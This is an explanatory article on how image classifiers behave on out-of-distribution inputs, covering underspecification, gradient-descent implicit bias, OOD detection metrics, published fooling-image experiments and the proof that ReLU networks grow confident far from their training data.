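# How image models respond to inputs unlike their training data

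## What training fixes about a predictor and what it leaves open

An image model is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns an answer such as the name of an object, a probability or a sentence. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is stored as 150,528 numbers, and the program accepts any 150,528 numbers. Photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible grids. The model also returns an answer for television static or the black frame from a camera with its lens cap on, usually in the same format and without a warning.

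Most research on the problem uses image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The standard training set is ImageNet, about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the web in 1,000 classes. Engineers choose a classifier's architecture, which is the sequence of arithmetic steps from pixels to answer. Training sets the millions of numbers used in those steps, called weights, which start at initial values that are usually random. A loss function measures how badly the answers on the training examples miss the correct labels, and an optimiser, usually a form of gradient descent, moves the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The finished function is a learned predictor, and the source of its examples (here, web photographs of 1,000 kinds of thing) is its training distribution.

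The last steps inside a classifier matter for everything that follows. The final hidden layer turns the picture into a vector of numbers, the features. From the features the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities adding up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

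Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and car into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The largest, 67%, is the softmax confidence. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, as do −98, −99 and −100, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The confidence therefore measures cat's lead over dog and car, not how much the picture resembles a cat. The probabilities must also add up to one over the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

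### Unfamiliar in what way?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would almost never produce. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an OOD benchmark, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has arbitrarily little. People who test classifiers often use a simpler definition. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines an image as OOD if it contains no object from any of the known classes, even in the background.

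A badly blurred photograph of a dog can meet one of the two definitions and not the other. The training set may contain hardly anything like it, yet "dog" is still the right answer. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies this as covariate shift, a change in how the pictures look. Semantic shift is a change in what they show. For example, a sharp, well-lit photograph of an animal missing from the class list looks ordinary, but every answer available to the classifier is wrong. Users want the classifier to name the dog in the first case and to decline to name the animal in the second.

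OOD inputs are called near if they resemble the training data and far if they do not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten everyday classes, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far. They could not separate near from far by meaning for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they counted as near the datasets that are hard for existing methods to detect. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near as semantic shift alone and far as semantic shift plus a large change in appearance. White noise is far under any of these definitions, and a species of seal missing from the training classes is near.

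The simpler definition also has a practical drawback, since someone has to look at the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the popular OOD test sets for ImageNet and found that in three of them (Places, Species and the easy part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark) more than half the images showed an ImageNet class. A classifier that confidently recognised those objects received a lower score even though it was correct.

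### Many functions fit the same examples

Write the training loss out and the central difficulty is already visible. For examples x₁ to x_N with correct answers y₁ to y_N, it is

L(w) = ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N; w), y_N)

where f(x; w) is the model's answer on x with weights w, and ℓ is the penalty for a miss. Every term contains a training input. Two functions that agree on all the training inputs therefore have the same loss, however wildly they differ elsewhere, and nothing in the loss can favour one over the other. Something else has to choose between them: the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser.

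Suppose a picture has just two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and they are equal in every training picture, so each one has the form (t, t). The correct answer is the common brightness t, and the model is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On a training picture the model returns (w₁ + w₂)t, which is right for every t exactly when w₁ + w₂ = 1. A whole line of weight pairs (w₁, w₂) satisfies this condition. On the unfamiliar picture (1, 0), the model returns w₁, which can be any number as long as w₂ = 1 − w₁.

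| Rule | Weights | Answer on (0.6, 0.6) | Answer on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10x₁ − 9x₂ | (10, −9) | 0.6 | 10 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent from (3, −3) | (3.5, −2.5) | 0.6 | 3.5 |

More training pictures of the same kind would not help distinguish the five rules. The usual check, a test on pictures held out from training, would not help either. Those pictures come from the same source and also have equal pixels, so all five rules would get a perfect score.

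The last two rows come from a short calculation. On a picture (t, t), the squared error is (w₁t + w₂t − t)². Its slope with respect to either weight is 2t²(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. Their difference therefore stays fixed while their sum approaches 1. If the weights start at (0, 0), their difference is 0, so they end at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (3, −3), their difference is 6, so they end at (3.5, −2.5), the only pair with sum 1 and difference 6. The 3.5 on the unfamiliar picture comes from the starting weights.

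*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that when a linear model has more weights than examples and a loss such as squared error, gradient descent that reaches zero loss ends at the perfect fit nearest to its initial weights. This is because, as just seen, each step is a combination of training inputs, so the weights cannot move in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. Changing the step size or taking the examples in random batches does not affect this result.

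Changing the optimiser does make a difference. Gunasekar and colleagues also analyse mirror descent, a family of methods that use other measures of distance between weights. One of these methods multiplies weights where gradient descent adds to them, so in the two-pixel problem it preserves their ratio rather than their difference. If both methods start at (3, 1), gradient descent ends at (1.5, −0.5) and the multiplicative method ends at (0.75, 0.25). Their outputs on the picture (1, 0) are therefore 1.5 and 0.75.

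The designer's choice of architecture can exclude some of the weights that fit the training examples, or all but one pair. If both pixels share a single weight, only (0.5, 0.5) fits, so the answer on (1, 0) must be 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a model that computes each weight as the square of another number. No weight can then be negative, which rules out 10x₁ − 9x₂ and limits the answer on (1, 0) to between 0 and 1.

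Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a matching theorem for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If the training inputs all lie in some subspace, the final weights are the sum of a part inside the subspace, which the data determine, and the part of the initial weights perpendicular to it, which training does not change. In the two-pixel problem, these parts are (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −3), which add up to (3.5, −2.5). They then looked for the same pattern in large networks. Pre-training, meaning earlier training on another, usually larger dataset, gives a network different initial weights. If the pattern holds, pre-training should help with pictures outside the range of the training data and make little difference within it.

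The experimental results roughly matched the theorem's prediction. The experiments used 78 networks trained only on ImageNet as a baseline and tested whether 55 pre-trained networks did better on altered test sets than their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection made to resemble the original, the largest gain by any pre-trained network was 1.80 percentage points. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings, some gained substantially. The test is not a clean one, since one of the pre-trained networks had started from two billion web images, very probably including many drawings.

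Nonlinear networks do not follow the nearest-fit rule exactly. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies small networks of ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and identifies a selection effect that depends on the data and has no counterpart in linear models. The underdetermination argument still holds without the rule, because it requires only a loss computed from training inputs and a model flexible enough to fit them in more than one way.

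### Arbitrary, random, inaccurate

Here, an answer is arbitrary when the training data do not fix it. An arbitrary answer need not be random. Gradient descent from (0, 0), for example, gives 0.5 on the picture (1, 0) every time. Engineers also commonly add weight decay, a small pull of all weights towards zero. In the two-pixel problem this shrinks the initial difference towards zero, so every starting point leads to nearly the same answer, about 0.5. That answer is repeatable but still arbitrary, because it comes from weight decay rather than from any picture. Large networks can also behave regularly. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found many whose answers drift towards one constant as inputs become less familiar. When the initial weights or the order of the examples are random, the arbitrary part of the answer varies from one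 training run to the next.

An answer can be inaccurate only if the input has a correct answer. The input (1, 0) has none, because two unequal pixels have no common brightness, so 3.5 cannot be called inaccurate there. White noise given to an animal classifier has no correct class either. A blurred image of a dog does have a correct class, so an arbitrary answer may be wrong or may happen to be right.

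Errors can also be systematic. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a training set in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A classifier that relies on the background will make mistakes on cats in gardens because the training set contained too few pictures of them. Confidence is a largely separate matter, and it can be high even when the answer is arbitrary. For ReLU classifiers, there is a proof that confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far from the data in almost any direction.

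### Why static is so far away

The two-pixel problem simplifies a real property of photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same value because they show the same patch of wall, sky or skin. If each pixel's value is plotted against its neighbour's, most of the points lie near the diagonal. In static, each pixel takes its value independently, so the points fill the whole square.

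The difference becomes very large over a full picture. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, two independent, evenly distributed values fall within 0.1 of each other 19% of the time. A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 25,088 side-by-side pairs, so in an image of random static the share of close pairs is almost always between 18% and 20%. In a portrait against a plain wall, most pairs are close. Static could in principle produce such a portrait by chance, but the probability is too small for anyone ever to see it happen.

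A classifier's training therefore provides very little information about how it should respond to large, unrelated jumps between neighbouring pixels. It provides some, because photographs have edges and some grain, so their neighbouring pixels do not always match exactly. The black frame is unusual in the opposite way, because its neighbouring pixels match perfectly and it has none of the edges or texture of a photograph.

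A program built to tell static from photographs can do so easily. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects pictures with a changed appearance almost perfectly. It also reports that existing detection methods rely too much on appearance and so tend to reject odd-looking pictures of known classes. But training does not reward a classifier for checking whether its input is a photograph, because every training image was one.

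### Networks that agree on the test and differ off it

If the argument is right, networks that differ only in their random starting conditions should score similarly on ordinary test pictures but differently on unusual ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran that experiment across several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

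*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plain-language account of the research, describes fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the same data by the same procedure. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Their accuracy was practically equal on the ordinary ImageNet test. On ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to the same test pictures, the spread in accuracy was orders of magnitude wider for some corruptions. Networks that did better than the rest on one corruption did not reliably do so on another. A much larger model, pre-trained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the seed of its final training stage varied.

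Two medical systems behaved the same way. One grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and its performance varied more with the random seed on images from a type of camera absent from training than it did on ordinary tests. The other identifies skin conditions, and its accuracy within particular skin types varied with the seed while its overall accuracy held steady.

Jordan (2023) later ran a larger and more careful replication, described in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Some of the spread on any test is luck, because a network that happens to get a few more of a finite set of pictures right would lose that advantage on a fresh set. Jordan derived a formula that removes this luck and applied it to 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with an average ImageNet accuracy of 71.0%. With the luck removed, the standard deviation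 between copies was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, 0.179 on ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual settings), 0.181 on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and 0.257 on ImageNet Sketch. A copy's accuracy on one of these sets was almost unrelated to its accuracy on another, except that accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, which both contain many drawings, were weakly correlated.

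The direction of the effect agrees with D'Amour and colleagues, and Jordan presents it as support for the theory of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. The effect is much smaller, though. The standard deviation on sketches is a quarter of a point, more than seven times the figure for ordinary pictures, but few users would notice it. Other properties can vary far more between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of pictures for which one can prove that no small change to the pixels alters the model's answer, and finds a gap of 83% between the best and worst of ten seeds.

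Even on familiar pictures, the training data determine a network's average accuracy much more closely than its individual answers. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed, but multiplied a single weight in one of each pair by 1.001 at the start. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 5.19% for pairs with entirely different seeds. All these tests use pictures with a correct class, because accuracy cannot be calculated without one. By the same argument, training should leave the answers to static just as open, but accuracy cannot measure this.

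### Measuring whether a detector notices

Most users have only one network, so they can't compare many trained networks to see where they disagree. Their usual safeguard is a detector, which gives each input a familiarity score and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. The simplest detector uses the softmax confidence as the score. Researchers mostly judge detectors by two numbers, which a small made-up example can illustrate.

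FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD pictures a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. Lower is better. For example, a detector might give twenty familiar pictures scores of 3 and every whole number from 6 to 24, and five OOD pictures scores of 2, 4, 5, 8.5 and 15.5. Accepting pictures that score at least 6 admits nineteen of the twenty familiar pictures, or 95%. It also admits the OOD pictures that scored 8.5 and 15.5, so FPR95 is two out of five, or 40%.

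AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores above a randomly chosen OOD one, with ties counting half. Twenty familiar pictures and five OOD ones make 100 pairs. The OOD picture at 2 scores below all twenty familiar ones, those at 4 and 5 below nineteen each, the one at 8.5 below sixteen and the one at 15.5 below nine. So 83 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

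FPR95 and AUROC can change by very different amounts. If the score of the familiar picture at 6 drops to 4.5, the threshold has to drop too, which also lets in the OOD picture at 5. FPR95 rises from 40% to 60%, while AUROC falls only from 83% to 82%.

Published FPR95 figures may not be comparable, because researchers disagree about which class is "positive". Bitterwolf and colleagues fix acceptance of familiar pictures at 95%, as above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD pictures as the positive class. Read literally, their definition means catching 95% of the OOD pictures and counting the familiar ones rejected by mistake. In the made-up case, this would mean rejecting everything up to 15.5, including eleven familiar pictures in twenty, or 55%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, also calls OOD pictures positive but still sets its threshold by the familiar ones. AUROC is the same whichever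 class is positive.

FPR95 can be very high on near-OOD pictures. The Galápagos fur seal, for example, is not an ImageNet class, but the sea lion is. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, built on a large pre-trained network, had an FPR95 of 98% on photographs of the fur seal. A network of the same type, trained on a longer class list that included "fur seal", named the animal correctly in 92% of them, so the pictures were not too hard to tell apart.

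## Images evolved to fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a trained classifier would label with near-certainty. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results were static or abstract patterns, which researchers now call fooling images.

The experiment used two classifiers. AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, gave a wrong first answer on 42.6% of ordinary test photographs. LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, and had an error rate of 0.94%.

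### How the search worked

The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes pictures at random and keeps the changes that raise a score. This one, MAP-Elites, stores the best picture found so far for each class. At every step it picks a stored picture, alters it and runs the result through the classifier. The altered picture replaces the stored picture for any class in which it gets a higher confidence. The algorithm needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights.

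Nguyen and colleagues stored the pictures in two ways. The direct encoding keeps a separate number for every pixel (three per pixel in colour) and starts from random noise. Since the numbers change independently, the pictures keep looking like static. The indirect encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One change to this network can alter the whole picture. For example, a bell curve applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine wave applied to the vertical coordinate makes repeating bands down the picture.

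CPPNs can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used them to evolve pictures of objects by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for a picture often matched the name a visitor had given it. So the encoding does not explain why the search produced unrecognisable pictures.

The team also made images without evolution, using gradient ascent. This method calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen class, then adjusts all the pixels to raise that probability. It works like training, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed, and it requires access to those weights. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, it produced mostly unrecognisable images that reached 99.99% confidence.

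### What the classifiers answered

With either encoding, LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations. None of the static looked like a digit. The CPPN patterns had a little more in common with their labels. Patterns labeled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those labeled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although the search reached 99% or more in 45 classes. CPPN patterns reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs as 60.3% overall and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. It would therefore have been hard to set a confidence threshold that rejected the patterns without also rejecting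 many photographs.

Some of the patterns also fooled a second network. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the AlexNet design from different random weights, the two copies chose the same label for 64.4% of the patterns evolved against either one. With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be around 0.1%, so both copies must have learned many of the same cues. But both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1% of the patterns. Most of the extreme confidence was specific to the copy used in the search, as one would expect if a network's answers depend partly on its starting weights. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on the label for about a fifth of the patterns.

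Averaging the confidence of several networks did not prevent fooling either. With three networks of different designs, the search still found images that received a mean confidence of 90% or more in 231 classes.

### Why a few stripes are enough

Many of the patterns contain some feature of their class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain the results by arguing that a classifier only has to learn the features that separate one class from the others, not everything a member of the class must have. Red stitching on white distinguishes baseballs from the other 999 classes, and the network was never penalised during training for accepting the stitching without the ball.

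The search only has to find an image that puts one class's logit far enough above the rest. If the 999 rival logits are equal, softmax gives the leading class 99% confidence once its logit is ahead by ln(99 × 999), or about 11.5. Repeating a feature can raise confidence. When the team erased some of the repeated elements from their patterns, confidence often dropped slightly, even though real objects rarely have so many copies of features such as buttons or stitches.

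The formula may also explain why the search did worst on cats and dogs, for which ImageNet has many closely related classes. If one rival breed's score is only 2 below the top score, confidence cannot exceed 88%, however low the other classes score. Nguyen and colleagues offer this explanation and another, that the network had learned cats and dogs better because it had seen so many of them, but their experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

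"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" contrasts classifiers with generative models, which also estimate how probable the picture itself is. In principle, such a model could discount a confident label on an improbable picture. The generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet, so the idea could not be tested there.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) disputes the claim that people cannot recognise the pictures. In one test, 200 people saw 48 of the CPPN patterns, each with two labels, and guessed which label the classifier had assigned and which was random. They were right 74% of the time. In a separate test, people also did better than chance on all eight of the static-like images.

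Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that when people could choose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the network only about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Some of this agreement came from pictures that do resemble their labels, such as the "chainlink fence". They then ran a harder test, in which all four labels on offer suited the picture's obvious features. For a glowing orange curve that the network had called a volcano, the other choices were lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement was only 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, whereas the network had been more than 99% confident even though it could have chosen any of those labels. The result supports the explanation of Nguyen and colleagues, since people noticed the same orange curve but did not find it enough to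 settle on a volcano.

### Retraining with a "fooling" class

Adding fooling images to the training set under their own label did not stop LeNet from being fooled by new ones. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the network with an eleventh class of 6,000 CPPN patterns, evolved new patterns to fool the retrained network, and added 1,000 of those to the training set. They repeated the process until they had fifteen networks. The median confidence for newly evolved patterns fell to 72.52% with the fourth network but was back at 99.15% with the fifteenth, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

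One round of retraining worked much better on ImageNet. The team added 9,000 patterns, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class, and retrained AlexNet. The median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. This is plausible, because a digit is a few smooth strokes on a plain background, whereas a photograph has grain, shading and clutter that CPPNs seldom produce. A test with 70 Picbreeder pictures supports their view. The retrained AlexNet put 45 of these in the fooling class, although they showed recognisable things and it had not been trained on CPPN pictures like them. It had apparently learned to detect the generator's style. This helps defend against more pictures in that style, but the retraining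 experiments used no static, so they give no reason to expect protection against it.

### Static that nobody searched for

With the settings that *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) lists for the original experiment, one run of the pixel search tried about eight million images to fill 1,000 places and discarded the rest. The 45 classes above 99% therefore show that confidently misclassified static exists, but they give almost no evidence of how often ordinary static gets a confident answer. Measuring that requires generating noise without using the classifier's response and counting every answer.

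Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled classifiers with random noise instead of evolved images. They gave an MNIST classifier 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, in which each pixel value comes independently from a bell curve, and it assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit on 98.35% of them. A CIFAR-10 classifier assigned more than 50% confidence to some class on 93.4% of 1,000 samples. They concluded that the evolutionary search was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. However, these rates depend on the strength of the noise. They also argue that stronger noise makes networks of this kind more confident. Many larger networks instead drift towards a constant, less confident answer.

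The networks mistook noise for only some of the classes. Of the MNIST network's errors, 45.3% were classified as 5s and none as 8s. The CIFAR-10 network classified almost half of its errors as frogs and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. Goodfellow and colleagues could often get a chosen class, including ones that random noise had missed, by adding a single gradient step to a noise sample. This succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Even an MNIST network that they had trained to make no errors on plain Gaussian noise remained vulnerable to noise with such a step added.

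Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, studied a classifier's biases through the labels it gives to static, a method borrowed from experiments on human and animal vision. They ran one million noise images through an MNIST classifier and averaged the images that received each label. Pixels that don't affect the answer average to the same grey for every label, but if brightness at a pixel favours the answer 3, that pixel is slightly brighter in the average for 3. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like the digits, although no single noise image did. Used as templates to classify real test digits, the ten averages gave 25.8% accuracy, against 10% by chance, so the classifier's answers to static partly reflected its training data. On CIFAR-10 the averages did not resemble the classes, but they still classified real pictures with 23.71% accuracy.

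The network classified most of the noise as the digit 8. Borji and Lin suggest this is because 8 shares much of its structure with other digits, but Goodfellow and colleagues' network, trained on the same dataset, never classified noise as 8. The two experiments used different architectures and possibly different kinds of noise, so the digits alone cannot explain the result.

ImageNet classifiers have similar biases. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) tested four of them on 1,000 images of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as ImageNet photographs.

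| Network | Most common answer | Share of noise images | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | chain mail | 99.3% | prayer rug, 0.3% |
| DenseNet121 | prayer rug | 93.6% | chain mail, 6.0% |
| VGG16 | doormat | 98.9% | sandbar, 1.0% |
| ResNet50 | window screen | 78.8% | jean, 13.7% |

The percentages are shares of images, not confidences. Menn and colleagues propose that networks default to classes made of simple shapes, such as grids, when an image offers no other evidence. Static may also have more in common with woven or meshed material than with a dog, because it is a fine texture covering the whole frame. The training photographs seem to favour a group of classes, while the choice within that group depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, which has no classes for such materials, one network classified all 100 noise images as cats and another classified them all as birds.

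### The attack on newer networks

Gupta and colleagues repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another. They also tried a much simpler search, SPOOF, which starts from a black picture, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises the classifier's confidence in the target class. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

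| Search | Tries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN patterns, original budget | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN patterns, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Separate pixels, original budget | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Separate pixels, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

So AlexNet resisted static in 2014 largely because the search budget was too small. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three networks, was the easiest to fool with static, and SPOOF typically needed to change fewer than 4% of the pixels in a black picture. ViT-B/16 dates from 2020, however, so the retest does not cover the strongest vision models of 2025.

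Gupta and colleagues found retraining much less effective than Nguyen and colleagues had in 2014. With a fooling class added, the CPPN search still reached 84.0% on AlexNet, and the only large drop was for ResNet-50 against the pixel search, from 79.5% to 2.6%. The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which computes logits from features. Nguyen and colleagues retrained all of AlexNet, so their network could learn new features for recognising CPPN patterns.

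Fooling images also exist for models without a fixed list of classes, such as CLIP, which scores how well any caption fits a picture. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used gradient descent to find one image that fitted the titles of ten famous paintings at once. It scored 0.54 or 0.55 for every title, while the real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own. A random noise image scored only 0.12 to 0.18, so the high scores here came from the search.

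Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, alters correctly classified photographs by at least a chosen amount while keeping the network's label the same. As Borji raised this minimum on CIFAR-10, the objects turned into coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with about 100% confidence. A second network, which had not been used to make the alterations, gave the original label to 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures. Detectors based on confidence flagged none of the altered pictures, while one based on distances between features flagged them all until Borji adapted the method to evade it.

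## Why ReLU classifiers become certain far from their data

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had to search for their fooling images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common kind of classifier requires no such search if inputs can grow without limit. As an input moves farther in almost any direction, the classifier's softmax confidence approaches 100%.

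Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. It still explains why several popular fixes cannot work in general, and it led to experiments on real images.

### One linear rule per region

Because a ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, it is either on or off for any given input. When it is on, it passes on a weighted sum of its inputs plus a fixed offset. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its logits follow a linear rule:

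f(x) = Vx + b

For each class, the matrix V has one row that lists how much each pixel adds to that class's logit, and b has one offset.

When a unit switches, V and b change. A network with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own linear rule. The regions have flat sides and are convex, which means a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. Convolutions and average pooling are linear, and max pooling only adds more flat-sided regions, so this description also fits standard image networks such as ResNet-50.

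A toy network with two hidden units and two classes, cat and dog, illustrates these regions. At distance a along a ray from the all-zero input, the first unit outputs a, and the second outputs zero up to distance 2 and a − 2 after that. The last layer computes cat's lead over dog (cat's logit minus dog's) as −0.5 times the first output plus the second. Up to distance 2, the lead is −0.5a, so dog is ahead. Beyond that, the lead is −0.5a + (a − 2), or 0.5a − 2. Neither unit switches again, so this formula holds at every greater distance.

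### Following the ray outwards

The proof first shows that every ray eventually stays in a single region. The regions are convex, so each one contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

In that last region, the logit of class k at distance a is s_k a + c_k, where the slope s_k depends on the direction and on the class's row of V. The class with the steepest slope eventually takes the lead, whatever the offsets, and its lead over each rival grows in proportion to the distance. Its softmax confidence is

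p(class k) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(s_k − s_j)a − (c_k − c_j)))

where the sum runs over the other classes j. Every difference s_k − s_j is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 100%.

In the toy network, cat's lead of 0.5a − 2 is zero at a = 4, which gives 50% confidence. The lead grows to 3 at a = 10, which gives 95.3% confidence, and to 8 at a = 20, which gives 99.97%. This happens even if no training examples lie that far out. At large a, the class whose score rises most steeply wins, and training fitted the slopes to inputs with much smaller values of a.

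The theorem requires that no region have two identical rows in its matrix V. The toy network would break this condition if its last layer multiplied the second unit by 0.5 instead of 1. The lead beyond distance 2 would then be −0.5a + 0.5(a − 2) = −1, so the two logits would have the same slope and the network would stay 73% confident in dog however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking it unless the output is constant anyway, and a violation would affect only inputs in that region. Producing identical rows on purpose might keep confidence from rising far from the data, but they know of no way to train a network to do this.

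"Almost any direction" excludes directions along which two classes with different rows tie exactly for the steepest slope. Such directions exist, but a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one.

### Why rescaling the softmax does not help

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10, cat's lead in the toy network becomes 0.05a − 0.2. The lead still grows without limit, and the confidence reaches 95.3% at distance 64 instead of 10. A larger T increases the distance at which this happens, but also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, since these answers have high confidence. The theorem also still applies if the network has an extra "none of these" class, because that class adds one more logit with its own slope.

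Training several networks and checking whether they disagree has the same weakness, as Ulmer and Cinà (2020) showed in *Know Your Limits*. Far enough from the training data, each network's probabilities settle at fixed values, so their average and the spread between them settle too. The same is true of Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off. If the networks settle on different classes, a user can still see the disagreement, but it does not keep growing as the input moves farther from the data. The proof requires only one input value to grow, rather than all of them together, but it assumes that V has no zero entries in the final region. In their tests on two-dimensional toy data, most methods showed wide areas of constant uncertainty, though an ensemble trained to keep its members different showed this less.

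The features are more useful here than the probabilities because they usually keep growing along the ray. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts the responses of single cells, relies on a theorem that starts from the same fact about rays. If a density model estimates how probable the ReLU layers' feature vectors are, then under mild conditions the density falls to zero along almost every ray. A detector can therefore use the growth that makes the softmax overconfident to recognize inputs far from the training data.

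### Networks that fade out instead

A radial basis function (RBF) network has the opposite behaviour. It stores a set of centres, here the training examples x₁ to x_N, and computes the logit of class k as

f_k(x) = Σ w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Each term is a bump around one training example, γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and the weights w_kl set their heights. Far from all the examples, every bump is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax spreads probability evenly over the K classes.

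Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all ten probabilities lie between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond 2.64. The theorem shows that some classifiers do not become confident far from their data. However, RBF networks are hard to stack into many layers, which may be why they never became popular.

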